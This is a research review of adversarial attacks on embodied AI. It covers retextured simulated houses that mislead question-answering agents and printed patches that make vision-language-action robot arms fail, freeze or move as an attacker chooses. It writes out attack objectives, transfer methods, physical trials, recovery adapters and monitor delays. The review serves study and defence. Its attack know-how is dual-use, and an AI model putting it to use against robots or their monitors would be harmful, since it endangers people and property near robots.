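The textures for question answering, made with PACMAN-RL+Q as the surrogate, also transferred to three other agents. The table lists each pair of figures with unaltered houses first and altered houses second.

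| Agent | Difference from PACMAN-RL+Q | Accuracy, 30 steps away | Progress towards target, 50 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACMAN-RL+Q | none | 44.19% → 4.26% | 1.86 m → 0.10 m |
| NAV-GRU | another type of memory in the navigator | 43.72% → 6.23% | 1.76 m → 0.26 m |
| NAV-Reactive | no memory in the navigator | 43.73% → 5.25% | 1.51 m → −0.02 m |
| VIS-VGG | another network for processing images | 45.81% → 4.84% | 2.01 m → 0.06 m |

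Transfer this strong is unusual, but these agents are similar. NAV-GRU and NAV-Reactive differ from the surrogate in how they navigate, so there is little reason to expect them to answer differently when given the same views. VIS-VGG is a better test because it processes images with a different network. Liu and colleagues attribute its vulnerability to paying attention to similar views as the surrogate. Over 32 questions, 83.33% of the three most important views were the same for both agents, but 60% would have matched on average if each agent had picked three of the last five views at random.

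The attack was weaker in a different renderer. Liu and colleagues saved the altered houses and loaded them into the dataset's original renderer, which handles light more realistically and which they considered closer to the real world. The textures still misled all four agents, but less often. The researchers suggest that saving the scenes lost some information, that the two renderers draw the same scene slightly differently, and that the textures may have been fitted too closely to the first renderer. The test was done entirely in software, so a real room would add distortions from the printer, fabric and camera to the loss caused by changing renderers.

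Training on attacked scenes made the agent more robust. Liu's team trained one copy of PACMAN-RL+Q on equal numbers of clean and adversarial scenes, and another on clean scenes and scenes with random noise on the objects. The team then computed new attacks against each copy, using 110 questions in five houses with the agent starting 10 steps away. The ordinary agent answered 5.67% correctly, the noise-trained agent 8.49% and the adversarially trained agent 23.56%, which is still less than half of what PACMAN-RL+Q scored in unaltered houses from the same distance. The adversarially trained agent also did best when the test scenes contained only random noise, answering 38.87% correctly, compared with 32.90% for the noise-trained agent and 22.14% for the ordinary agent.

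### How much does the weighting over time add?

Liu and colleagues attribute their attack's strength partly to its use of the agent's history. Their main evidence is a comparison with MeshAdv and Zeng and colleagues' method, which both ignore that history. But the methods also differ in other ways, including which objects they alter, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of weighting the views.

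A separate experiment varied K, the number of views, from one to five. The attack on navigation grew stronger until K reached 3 and then levelled off. The attack on question answering gained less from extra views, because neighbouring views contain much the same objects. Several views are therefore better than one, at least for navigation. The experiment doesn't show that the attacker has to pick the right views, because choosing three out of five leaves out only two. A direct test would compare the chosen views with three random ones, or the computed weights with equal weights.

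In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of weighting frames when retexturing objects handled by a simulated robot arm. The robot failed 73.7% of its tasks with random weights, 82.1% with equal weights, and 88.1% with extra weight on moments when the view was changing quickly. Both the target and the weighting rule differ from Liu's, but the 6-point gain over equal weights suggests that weighting refines an attack that already works without it.

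The attack reduced the accuracy of NAV-Reactive, whose navigator has no memory, from 43.73% to 5.25%. This seems to further undermine the argument that the agent's memory is the weak point, but the drop is compatible with an attack on recent history if that history means five images. In the design that Das and colleagues published, the answering network still receives the last five images, and even the "memoryless" navigator looks at five frames at a time.

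The fall in the reactive navigator's progress towards the target is harder to interpret. Das and colleagues gave this navigator no stop action, so if Liu's team used it unchanged, textures designed to make a different agent stop must have sent it the wrong way. The evidence that altering more objects strengthens the attack is better than the evidence for weighting the views.

### Could anyone retexture a real room?

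The attacker can edit a file in a simulator, but in a house would have to resurface several objects with exact patterns. The objects in Liu's examples include doors, rugs, a sink and a window. The patterns are also so faint that the average error Sharif and colleagues measured from printing and scanning is more than two-thirds of the largest change Liu's team allowed. Stronger patterns could survive printing, but residents would be more likely to notice them.

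The attacker would also need a three-dimensional model of the room, a good surrogate model of the agent and some idea of what its owner will ask. Liu and colleagues proposed projectors or 3D printing for future work. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024) consider such methods costly and prefer to stick a patch on the target object. A single patterned object brought into the house is the more plausible threat. In simulation, Liu's attacks that altered only one object made the agent's answers considerably worse, particularly those about colour.

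Agents and tests have also changed since 2020. Newer benchmarks include HM-EQA, which *GraphEQA* (2024) describes as 500 multiple-choice questions about 267 scenes, and OpenEQA, which has open-ended questions such as whether any cayenne pepper is left at home. The PACMAN-RL+Q figures come from an early research agent, so they don't show how often current agents fail.

Chen, Tu and colleagues tested Liu's type of texture attack on a newer agent that searches simulated buildings for a named kind of object. The attack reduced the agent's average success rate only from 94.85% to 84.44%. About nine-tenths of that loss came from one of the six targets, a plant, where the success rate fell from 93.75% to 37.5%. The agent found the television monitor, bed, chair and sofa as often as before.

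Movement can help an agent overcome an attack, as the monitor result shows. When Chen, Tu and colleagues tested the agent's object detector from viewpoints all around a monitor, the texture made it miss the monitor in 85.12% of views, compared with 19.01% without an attack. The agent still reached the monitor in every episode, probably because a searching agent gets many views and may need only a few good ones. Chen, Tu and colleagues' own patch hid the monitor in 98.35% of views, and the agent still succeeded in 60% of episodes. The exact rates are uncertain because they used only one scene for each kind of object, but the results show that an attack's success on separate images can overstate its effect on an agent that keeps looking. PACMAN-RL+Q had less opportunity to recover because it answered from five images and the attack could make it stop walking.

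## Can a printed patch make a robot fail or follow the attacker?

An attacker who can't resurface a room may still be able to bring in a printed patch. In trials since 2024, such patches have made real robot arms fail at simple tasks. The most convincing evidence comes from an experiment with 200 runs. There is less evidence that a patch can make a robot do what the attacker wants. In one demonstration, a real arm froze or moved forward.

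### A patch for agents that search a building

Chen, Tu and colleagues designed a patch for attacking navigating agents that goes on the object the agent is looking for. Besides red, green and blue channels, the patch has an opacity channel, which sets how much of the object shows through. They suggest printing it on transparent paper.

The optimiser looks for the patch δ that maximises

E_v[ loss( f(R(S, δ, v)), y ) ]

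Here R renders the scene S with the patch from viewpoint v, f is the agent's object detector, and y is the correct output. The loss combines the detector's errors in naming and locating the object. The viewpoints lie on circles around the object, and the team keeps only those from which the detector identifies the object with high confidence. The team optimises the texture first and then the opacity, because optimising both together can produce a strong but conspicuous patch.

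Optimising a patch's texture over several viewpoints works better than optimising it for one. In 100 new views of a television monitor, the detector missed the monitor 74.38% of the time with a texture optimised for one view, and 89.26% with a texture optimised for 20. A random texture caused misses in 29.75% of views, about 11 percentage points more than no patch. Adjusting the opacity as well strengthened the patch further, but at 20% opacity, where the patch was nearly invisible, the detector missed the monitor in only 22.31% of views.

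In navigation tests across six kinds of object, the patches reduced the agent's average success rate by about 22 percentage points, roughly twice as much as retextured objects had. The success rate fell most for the monitor. The agent found the bed as often as before, but by less efficient routes.

Each kind of object was tested in only one scene, and the number of runs is unclear. The paper mentions 100 episodes per object, but it reports a 93.75% success rate for the plant without a patch, which is impossible with 100 episodes and fits 15 successes in 16. All the tests were in simulation. The navigation simulator can't render transparency, so the patches were more visible there than the team intended.

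### How a camera image becomes a movement

That agent has a separate detector, and the patch works by blinding it. A vision-language-action (VLA) model has no such component to attack. Most research in this area targets OpenVLA, an open-source VLA model for robot arms. OpenVLA divides the camera image into small squares and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the square shows. It also converts the words of the instruction into embeddings, and a large language model processes the whole sequence. The result is an action with seven parts:

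A = [ΔPx, ΔPy, ΔPz, ΔRx, ΔRy, ΔRz, gripper]

The first three numbers move the gripper along three axes, the next three rotate it, and the last opens or closes it. The arm makes this small movement, the camera takes a new image, and the model computes the next action.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, were among the first to attack such models with patches. They point out that a wrong output may be harmless. OpenVLA divides the range of each movement into 256 bins and chooses one, as a classifier chooses a class. Neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007 on the movement's scale, so an attack that shifts the choice by one bin barely changes what the arm does. The team therefore defined three attacks in terms of movement.

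The action discrepancy attack pushes a movement towards the far end of its range. If p_b is the probability of bin b, and v_b is the bin's value on a scale from about 0 to 1, the attacker minimises

(Σ_b p_b · v_b − v_far)²

The sum is the model's average movement, and v_far is the end of the range farther from the correct value. If the correct value is 0.7, for example, v_far is the bottom of the range.

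The position-aware attack works on the gripper's path. It minimises

α · cos(d′, d) + β / ‖d′ − d‖

where d is the correct movement in three dimensions, d′ is the movement under attack, and α and β are weights. The first term is lowest when the gripper moves in the opposite direction, and the second shrinks as the two movements grow further apart.

The targeted manipulation attack minimises −log p_T, where p_T is the probability of a bin the attacker chose. In the tests, that bin represented a value of zero, so a fully successful attack would stop the arm from moving along or rotating about a particular axis.

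### Failure rates in simulation

The team tested these attacks on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks that most later papers also use. It has four suites of ten tasks each, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The robot may have to pick up the black bowl between the plate and the ramekin, put a can of soup in a basket or open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The Long tasks take more steps and involve more varied objects. A run counts as a failure if the robot doesn't finish within the suite's step limit, which ranges from 220 to 520.

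Wang and colleagues ran each task 50 times. OpenVLA failed in 23.5% of runs without a patch and in 28.3% with a patch of random noise. It failed in every run with the strongest action discrepancy patch and in 89.7% of runs with the position-aware patch.

An ordinary misclassification attack, tested for comparison, also made the model fail in more than 99% of runs. The new objective mainly changed how far the arm strayed. Along the first axis, the average error with the new objective was 21.0% of the largest possible error, compared with 14.1% for the ordinary attack. Larger errors could be more dangerous to people nearby, even if the task fails either way.

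Failure rates varied more between attacks when the team computed the patches from recordings of real robots and then tested them in LIBERO. The action discrepancy patch still caused failure in every run, but the failure rate fell to 78.8% for the ordinary attack and 70.7% for the position-aware attack. Wang's team and some later teams call this condition "physical", which is misleading because the patches were still image files in simulated scenes.

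### How much access does the attacker need?

These attacks required access to every parameter of the model and knowledge of how it represents actions. The attack in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) requires access only to the two encoders, which turn the image and the instruction into embeddings. Its patch makes the image embeddings as different as possible from those produced without it, so the rest of the model works from distorted input. The patch isn't designed to cause any particular movement.

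The attacker maximises 0.8 · L_patch + 0.2 · L_align, where

L_patch = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(cos(pᵢ, p′ᵢ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(pᵢ, p′ₖ)/τ) ]

L_align = (1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ | cos(pᵢ, wⱼ) − cos(p′ᵢ, wⱼ) |

Here pᵢ and p′ᵢ are the embeddings of image square i without and with the patch, wⱼ is the embedding of word j, N and M are the numbers of squares and words, and τ is a constant. The cosine measures how similar two embeddings are. L_patch rises as a square's new embedding becomes less similar to the old one. L_align rises as the match between image and words changes, such as the match between a picture of a bowl and the word "bowl".

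In LIBERO, this attack made OpenVLA fail in every run. OpenVLA-OFT, a version with better fine-tuning, failed in 64.8% of runs, and π0, a VLA model with a different design, failed in 46.1%. The team computed a separate patch for each model, so these results don't show that a patch made for one model works on another. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also use a second camera on the robot's wrist, and the team pasted a different patch into each video stream, which a single printed sheet couldn't do.

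Many of the patches that both teams computed resemble the joints of a robot arm. Xu and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA's image encoder has learned to rely too heavily on the arm's appearance, because an arm fills a large part of almost every training image. Consistent with this, π0, which was trained with wrist cameras from the start, was the hardest of their three models to attack, but it differs from OpenVLA in many other ways. The patch in *When Robots Obey the Patch* doesn't look like an arm, but it transfers better than those of Wang's team.

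That paper assumes that the attacker has one VLA model as a surrogate and no access to the target. Its approach relies on different models representing images in similar ways. When the researchers fitted a linear map from the surrogate's image features to a target's, the map explained about 65% of the variation. If the map is good enough, then

‖Δg‖ ≥ σ · ‖Δz‖ − ε

where Δz is the change that the patch causes in the surrogate's features, Δg is the change in the target's, σ is the smallest factor by which the map stretches any change, and ε limits the error of the map. A large enough change in the surrogate must then cause some change in the target. The guarantee is empty if σ is close to zero, however, and a good average fit doesn't rule that out.

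The full method also adds faint noise to each training image to counteract the patch, so the patch has to work despite it. Two further terms draw the model's attention to the patch and make the patch's features resemble phrases such as "pick up" or "left". These additions seem to matter little. In one test, the target failed in 38.5% of runs with the full method and in 36.5% to 37.75% when the researchers left out any one addition. Without the terms that change the image features, it failed in only 14.25%.

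Patches made on OpenVLA transferred well to closely related models. One version of OpenVLA-OFT failed in 1.75% of runs without a patch and in 94.25% with one. π0's failure rate rose only from 8% to 14%, or to 16.5% with a patch computed from recordings of real robots. In tests by Xu and colleagues, patches of random noise raised π0's failure rate by about 5 percentage points, so much of the small effect on π0 may have come from having any patch in view, though the set-ups differ. Against other versions of OpenVLA-OFT, the failure rate also depended on patch size, rising from 20.25% to 79.25% as the patch grew from 3% to 10% of the image.

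An attacker may also have little footage of the robot at work. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, a different team from the one that published in 2024, computed a patch from just the first 10 to 40 frames of a run and applied it to the rest. They place the patch where the model's attention is strongest, then minimise

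− Σ d² − 12 · Σ cos(a′, u)

In the first sum, d is how far the patch shifts the model's attention for each object named in the instruction. In the second, a′ is the gripper's direction of movement under attack, and u is a direction that would put a sharp bend in its path. To find u, the team tries 100 random directions, fits a smooth curve through each extended path and picks the direction that increases the maximum curvature most. The team uses sharp bends as a proxy for irregular motion and doesn't claim that the bends measure failure directly.

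With 30 frames, this attack succeeded in 81.0% of runs on average, compared with about 59% for the 2024 action discrepancy attack under the same limit. With 10 frames, the averages were about 59% and 24%. The paper defines these figures as plain failure rates, but that can't be right, because the lowest is 12.0%, on the Long suite, where OpenVLA fails in nearly half its runs without any attack. The figures may cover only runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

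The attacker still needs the model's attention maps and other internal information. Computing the patch took about 50 seconds on a data-centre GPU, and the attacker would then have to print it, so the patch would probably have to work on a later run of the same task.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) need only submit images and instructions to the model and see the resulting actions, without access to its internals. They start from an ordinary picture and alter it with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture step by step. After each step, they adjust the picture slightly towards one that produces the attacker's chosen action. The result looks more like something that might belong in the room than like coloured static, at least according to six automated measures of image quality.

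To find the right nudge without gradients, the program tries K random variations and computes

g = (c/K) Σₖ (Lₖ − b) · εₖ

where εₖ is the noise that produced variation k, Lₖ measures how far the robot's action then is from the target, b is a reference value and c is a scaling constant. The picture then moves in the direction opposite to g, away from variations that made the attack worse.

This attack made OpenVLA fail in 86.0% of LIBERO runs and made π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that encodes actions differently, fail in every run. The program made 100 updates with K set to 2,048, so each patch needed about 205,000 queries per model. A stranger in a warehouse couldn't make that many queries, but someone who had bought the same robot might. Han's team also tested the transfer method from *When Robots Obey the Patch* on π0-FAST. It caused failure in 26.0% of runs, compared with 20.8% for an ordinary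 picture.

### How much does an ordinary patch do?

The last comparison shows that any unfamiliar object in view can disrupt a robot, so the fair baseline for an adversarial patch is an ordinary patch, as with the vehicle decals.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *One Patch, Many Policies* that an ordinary patch can have a large effect. They put a 25 cm square patch under an object that the robot has to handle. They designed the patch using a surrogate model, FastWAM, which is a world action model that predicts both how the scene will change and what the robot should do. They optimised the patch to maximise the change in the last internal representation before FastWAM produces its actions. One version measures this change as 1 − cos(h′, h), where h and h′ are the representations without and with the patch. They also calculated how the same patch would look from the overhead and wrist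 cameras, including where other objects would hide it.

The team tested the patch on five robot models. The table gives average failure rates across the four LIBERO suites for two of them, FastWAM and LaWAM. The attack on LaWAM tested whether the patch transfers between models.

| Attack | Target | No patch | Ordinary or random patch | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2024) | OpenVLA | 23.5% | 28.3% | 100% |
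| Xu and colleagues | OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% |
| Xu and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| Xu and colleagues | π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |
| Han and colleagues, by queries | OpenVLA | 23.5% | 39.5% | 86.0% |
| Han and colleagues, by queries | π0-FAST | 14.5% | 20.8% | 100% |
| Liu, Lin and colleagues | FastWAM | 4.5% | 37.8% | 67.5% |
| Liu, Lin and colleagues, by transfer | LaWAM | 1.0% | 7.8% | 63.3% |

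The adversarial pattern adds many failures in every row. But on FastWAM, a random patch alone produces more than half of the increase, and on the Long suite it raised the failure rate from 7% to 58%. The random patch had much less effect on LaWAM, so the effect depends heavily on the model. In the three OpenVLA results, a harmless patch of similar size added 5 to 21 percentage points to the failure rate, perhaps because the teams used different pictures and put them in different places.

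The simulated tests of the 2026 short-prefix attack have no such control. They especially needed one because the attack places its patch where the model's attention is strongest, which may be on top of the object the robot has to pick up. Patches worked better there than in random positions, but covering the object could explain part of that advantage.

### Failure is easier than control

These failure rates don't measure whether the robot followed the attacker. A run counts as a failure if the robot knocks over the bowl, freezes or runs out of time, whatever the attacker intended. A robot can also follow the attacker and still complete its task. When Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to suppress rotation about one axis, OpenVLA failed in 67.6% of runs, compared with more than 99% when they targeted movement along any of the three axes. They suggest that many tasks don't need that rotation,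 so an attack could control it without causing a failure.

In the targeted attacks, larger patches brought the model's actions closer to the attacker's chosen values, and a plotted path shows the arm moving less along the targeted axis. This is evidence that the attacker had some control, but only over part of the movement.

Han and colleagues measure control separately, with a score they call attack precision:

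AP = (1/N) Σᵢ (steps in run i that match the target action / all steps in run i)

A robot that is merely confused would score low on precision. The researchers report high precision and conclude that the failures come from the attacker's chosen action. But the target actions were constant, such as staying still or moving forward, and a patch can produce a constant action regardless of where objects are. To make the arm pick up a different object, the patch would have to cause different actions as the arm approached, gripped and lifted it.

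In the attack by Liu, Lin and colleagues, the attacker chooses which object the robot will mishandle, but not what the robot does instead. The attacker slides the same patch under the chosen object, without recomputing the pattern.

### Trials on real arms

In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested their action discrepancy patch in 100 runs with a UR10e industrial arm, which had to grasp, place and manipulate objects in view of a fixed webcam. The attack succeeded in just over 43% of runs. They did not report how often the arm failed without the patch, so some of these may be ordinary failures. VLA models often fail on real robots without an attack. In the 2026 short-prefix trial, OpenVLA failed in 28% of runs on one task and 42% on another with no patch in view.

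The rate was also far below the 100% in simulation. Printing and filming probably weakened the pattern. A real arm's controller may smooth out brief errors in its path, and slack in the joints may absorb small ones, but the team didn't measure either effect.

*When Robots Obey the Patch* offers much less physical evidence. The researchers ran three tasks three times each with the patch in view, and the robot failed every time. They describe this as a qualitative assessment. Nine failures in nine runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as low as about 72%. The paper also gives no count of failures without the patch.

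Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the best-documented trial. They printed an 18 cm square patch, mounted it on a rigid support facing the overhead camera and used OpenVLA to control a ROKAE arm. They ran each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. The arm put a bottle of ranch dressing into a pot in 36 runs without the patch and 6 with it. It moved a toy tiger from one bowl to another in 29 runs without the patch and 4 with it.

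Chance can't plausibly explain drops of that size. But the team didn't test a blank or randomly patterned panel, so the trial doesn't show how much of the effect came from the pattern. In the simulated tests of OpenVLA, ordinary patches added at most 21 percentage points to the failure rate, compared with 60 and 50 points in this trial, which suggests that the pattern caused most of the effect. The panel also faced the camera almost squarely, which is the easiest angle for an attacker.

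Han and colleagues ran the only one of these physical trials that aimed for a particular action. They asked a Franka arm to put a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped when they put the printed patch in view, carried on when they took it away, and stopped again when they put it back. They also made the arm move forward when it shouldn't have. The repeated stopping and starting makes coincidence unlikely, but the paper doesn't give the number of runs or describe a test on the real arm with an ordinary picture in the same place.

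## Does the harm end when the patch is removed?

The Franka arm that froze when Han's team showed it a printed patch resumed its task once they took the patch away, but it had stayed in place in the meantime. A patch that makes an arm move can leave the arm and the objects around it in the wrong place. In simulated tests from 2026, about two seconds of bad movements made a robot fail most of the tasks it would otherwise have completed, even though its cameras had a clear view for the rest of the run.

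### Why errors compound

A robot works in a closed loop, where each action changes the state from which it makes its next decision. VLA models learn mainly from successful demonstrations, which contain few examples of how to continue after a mistake. One wrong movement can therefore produce a camera image unlike those in the training data, which makes another wrong movement more likely.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how fast this can get worse. A model that errs with probability ε in the situations its demonstrations cover can make as many as T²ε mistakes in T steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square with a short calculation. The robot makes its first error at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it never finds its way back, it loses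 that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. The expected loss is

Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) · (T − t + 1), summed over t from 1 to T

With ε at 0.001, the loss is 4.9 steps in a 100-step run and 18.8 steps in a 200-step run, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the loss.

This calculation assumes the robot never recovers from an error. Ross and colleagues also prove a milder limit, uTε. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if an expert takes over afterwards, and ε is now the error rate in the situations the robot itself gets into. If the expert could correct any mistake within a few steps, u would be small and the loss would grow only in proportion to T. An attacked robot usually has no expert to take over, so the model that made the error has to recover by itself.

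Errors can grow even faster when actions are continuous, like the movements of an arm. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that for simple models the growth can be exponential in the length of the task, even in systems where small disturbances die out by themselves. Action chunks, which are short sequences of movements that the robot executes before it processes a new image, can reduce this growth, but they also make the robot slower to correct errors (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026, *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*). In OpenVLA-OFT, a single misread image can spoil a whole chunk, which lasts eight steps, or 0.4 seconds.

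### Recovery from faults and interrupted attacks

Non-adversarial disturbances can also have lasting effects. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) locked one joint of a simulated arm for a set number of steps, then released it and let the VLA model continue. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the model completed the task. They concluded that a robot needs to correct its movements while the fault lasts. A module that did this raised the average success rate of π0.5, a successor to π0, from 48.4% to 55.2% in tests where one joint stayed locked throughout.

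Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, tested agents that use a learned model of the world to choose their actions. They made faint changes to the whole camera image during the first half of a run, the second half or all of it. One agent, R2-Dreamer, had an average score across five kinds of attack of 0.52 when the attack lasted the whole run, 0.71 when it covered the first half and 0.78 when it covered the second, where 1 is the best possible score. When only every fourth image was attacked, the agent scored 0.93, close to its 0.95 with random noise on the same images, so it seems to recover well from brief disturbances.

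Zhang and colleagues attribute the greater harm of early attacks to the agent's memory, which carries corrupted information forward. But an early attack can also leave the agent's body in a bad position with half the run still to go, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Neither study shows whether an optimised attack does more lasting harm than other disturbances that cause equally large errors in the robot's actions.

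### Restoring the robot to the same moment

In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the harm ends when the patch is removed. They attacked OpenVLA-OFT in the LIBERO simulator with patches made using Xu and colleagues' method, which distorts the model's image embeddings. Each patch covered 5% of the image and was pasted into both the third-person and wrist-camera views. With the patch in view throughout, the success rate fell from 91% to 9% on LIBERO-Long and from 94% to 20% on LIBERO-Goal. With a random patch, the rates were 80% and 95%, respectively.

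To find out what harm remained without the patch, the team saved the state of the simulator at the end of an action chunk, removed the patch and let the unchanged model continue. They measured

Q(s, H) = Pr(the task succeeds within H steps | state s, no patch)

where s describes the robot and its surroundings, and H is the number of steps left before the time limit. The model and the simulator are deterministic, so Q is either 0 or 1 for any single run, and the recovery rate is the share of runs in which it is 1. For each run, the team compared the attack with its controls at the same moment, so every version had the same number of steps left.

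They measured the attack's length from when the patch began to affect the robot's actions. At the end of each chunk, they compared the actions the model would choose with and without the patch. They counted the attack as starting when the difference twice in a row exceeded the 95th percentile of the differences caused by a random patch. This typically happened at step 58 on LIBERO-Long and step 10 on LIBERO-Goal.

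LIBERO's standard snapshot doesn't save enough to restart a run exactly. It omits the gripper controller's internal command, the latest observation and some variables that affect where fixtures stand and how they look. Without the fixture variables, some pixels differed by up to 198 on a 0–255 scale, even though the saved physics was identical. The team added the missing items and checked that a restored run repeated the original actions exactly.

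### What the controls rule out

A low recovery rate would not by itself show that the optimised pattern was responsible. Wu and colleagues therefore tested three simpler explanations.

The patch might do lasting harm just by covering part of the view. To test this, the team used a random patch of the same size in the same place.

Any equally large errors might also do as much harm, whatever caused them. In the deviation-matched control, the robot sees no patch, but the team adds an error to its actions at each chunk:

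η = ρ · u / m(u)

Here u is a random direction, m(u) is the average absolute value of its components, and ρ is the average size of the error the adversarial patch caused at the same point in the run. Dividing by m(u) and multiplying by ρ gives the random error the same average size as the adversarial one.

But random errors that change direction at every chunk may partly cancel out, while the patch keeps pushing the arm in much the same direction. On LIBERO-Long, the cosine similarity between consecutive errors was 0.81 with the adversarial patch and 0.37 with a random one. The team therefore used the same u for the whole run in the fixed-direction control.

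The table shows how often the robot completed its task after the disturbance stopped. Without any disturbance, it completed the task in every run included here.

| Suite | Chunks after onset | Adversarial patch | Fixed-direction | Deviation-matched | Random patch | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0 | 77.9% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% | 77 |
| Long | 1 | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% | 75 |
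| Long | 2 | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% | 74 |
| Long | 5 | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% | 69 |
| Goal | 0 | 96.8% | 100.0% | 98.9% | 100.0% | 93 |
| Goal | 1 | 93.5% | 96.7% | 94.6% | 97.8% | 92 |
| Goal | 2 | 75.0% | 92.4% | 95.7% | 96.7% | 92 |
| Goal | 5 | 39.3% | 85.4% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 89 |

After five chunks (two seconds) on LIBERO-Long, the robot recovered in 25 of 69 runs with the adversarial patch and in 60 of 69 with the fixed-direction errors, a gap of 50.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 37.7 to 62.3). The gap appeared in all ten LIBERO-Long tasks and in nine of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks. The blocked view, the average size of the errors and a constant error direction each explain only a small part of the harm.

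On LIBERO-Goal, the patch did little lasting harm in the first chunk, probably because the attack usually began before the arm had reached anything.

OpenVLA-OFT chooses its actions from the current observation, so corrupted memory can't explain these results, though it might for the world-model agents. The effect must come from the positions of the arm and the objects. Wu and colleagues did not identify what makes those positions so bad. Both action controls match only the average error across the numbers that make up an action, so a patch that concentrated its error on the gripper could do more harm than a random error of the same average size. The patch might also tend to cancel whatever movement the task requires, which a random direction would rarely do.

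The researchers looked for permanent damage to the scene and found little. No object left the workspace, and every failed run ended because the robot ran out of steps. On LIBERO-Long, the arm touched the scene for an average of 8.9 steps under attack, 3.9 with a random patch and 0.5 without a patch. On LIBERO-Goal, it hardly touched anything in any condition.

More time might therefore have saved some of these runs, but evidence from ordinary failures suggests it wouldn't have saved most. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) doubled the step limit on LIBERO-Long for three VLA models that were not under attack. Success rates rose by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points.

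Wu and colleagues also tested the original OpenVLA, which shares most of its network with OpenVLA-OFT but produces its actions differently. Five chunks' worth of time after the attack began, OpenVLA recovered in about 3% of 33 runs on LIBERO-Long, compared with 42.4% after a random patch. This comparison rules out the covered view as the explanation, but the team didn't run the two action controls on this model, so it doesn't rule out others.

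These patches came from one attack method, and the team pasted them into simulated images at a fixed position. A printed patch would appear at different sizes and angles as the wrist camera moved, so it might steer the arm less consistently. No one has repeated the experiment on a real robot, where a collision could also do permanent damage.

### Can a model learn to recover?

Wu and colleagues then trained a recovery adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the model acts after an attack has begun. They collected states from attacked runs and kept those from which the original model succeeded if the patch disappeared but failed if it stayed. In these states, the adapter learned to reproduce, with the patch in view, the actions that the original model would choose without it. The training minimised

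‖π_θ(image with patch) − π₀(image without patch)‖₁ + λ · L_clean

where π_θ is the model with the adapter, π₀ is the original model, and L_clean is the error on ordinary demonstrations, weighted by λ so that the model keeps its normal skills.

In the tests, the patch stayed in view and the team switched the adapter on at a set time, so the results don't depend on how well a detector works. The test patches were new but came from the same attack method. On LIBERO-Long, the success rate was 7.7% without the adapter, 47.4% when it started one chunk after the attack began and 20.5% when it started five chunks after. On LIBERO-Goal, the rates were 21.4%, 88.1% and 39.3%.

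The special training data did not give the adapter an advantage over ordinary adversarial fine-tuning, in which the team pasted patches onto images from successful demonstrations. Ordinary fine-tuning achieved 48.7% after one chunk and 21.8% after five on LIBERO-Long. With 26 test runs per trained model on that suite, small differences between the methods mean little. The effect of delay was much larger and appeared with every method that used adversarial images. Training on images with altered colours and lighting but no patches didn't help.

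### How quickly must help arrive?

A working robot would need a monitor to trigger the adapter, and monitors are often slow. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) measured the delay of an existing failure detector, SAFE-MLP, on LIBERO's long tasks. In three of four settings, the detector raised the alarm after the failure had begun. In one of them, the delay averaged 27% of the run's length, or about 136 steps in a run of 500. The adapter had lost most of its benefit after five chunks, which is less than a third of that delay. The paper's own detector raised the alarm slightly before the failure began.

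Another type of monitor looks for disagreement between overlapping action chunks. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) reports that this type can detect failures late because the disagreement has to persist before the score crosses the threshold. An adversarial patch may be especially hard for it to catch, since the errors a patch causes are fairly consistent from one chunk to the next, but this has not been tested.

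Even a fast monitor may have little time. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) restored simulated runs, again without an attacker, at every chunk to find the last moment when an OpenVLA-OFT robot could still recover. Only 14 of 66 failed runs contained any moment when the model had an estimated chance of at least 50% of succeeding by just continuing. In those runs, the last such moment typically came at step 44 of 220. A randomly timed alarm would be too late in about 73% of recoverable failures, so a late alarm doesn't always mean that the monitor is poor.

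The number of recoverable runs rose from 14 to 34 when the team added a scripted response, in which the arm pauses, puts down anything it is holding and pulls back before the model resumes. But the same script made recovery less common in two tests of deliberately weakened models. Interruptions also waste time when nothing is wrong. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues consider a case where the response is to stop and start again, and a reset uses as many resources as ten successful runs. They calculate that even a detector that spots every failure instantly is then worth using only if it interrupts no more than about 2% to 3% of successful runs.

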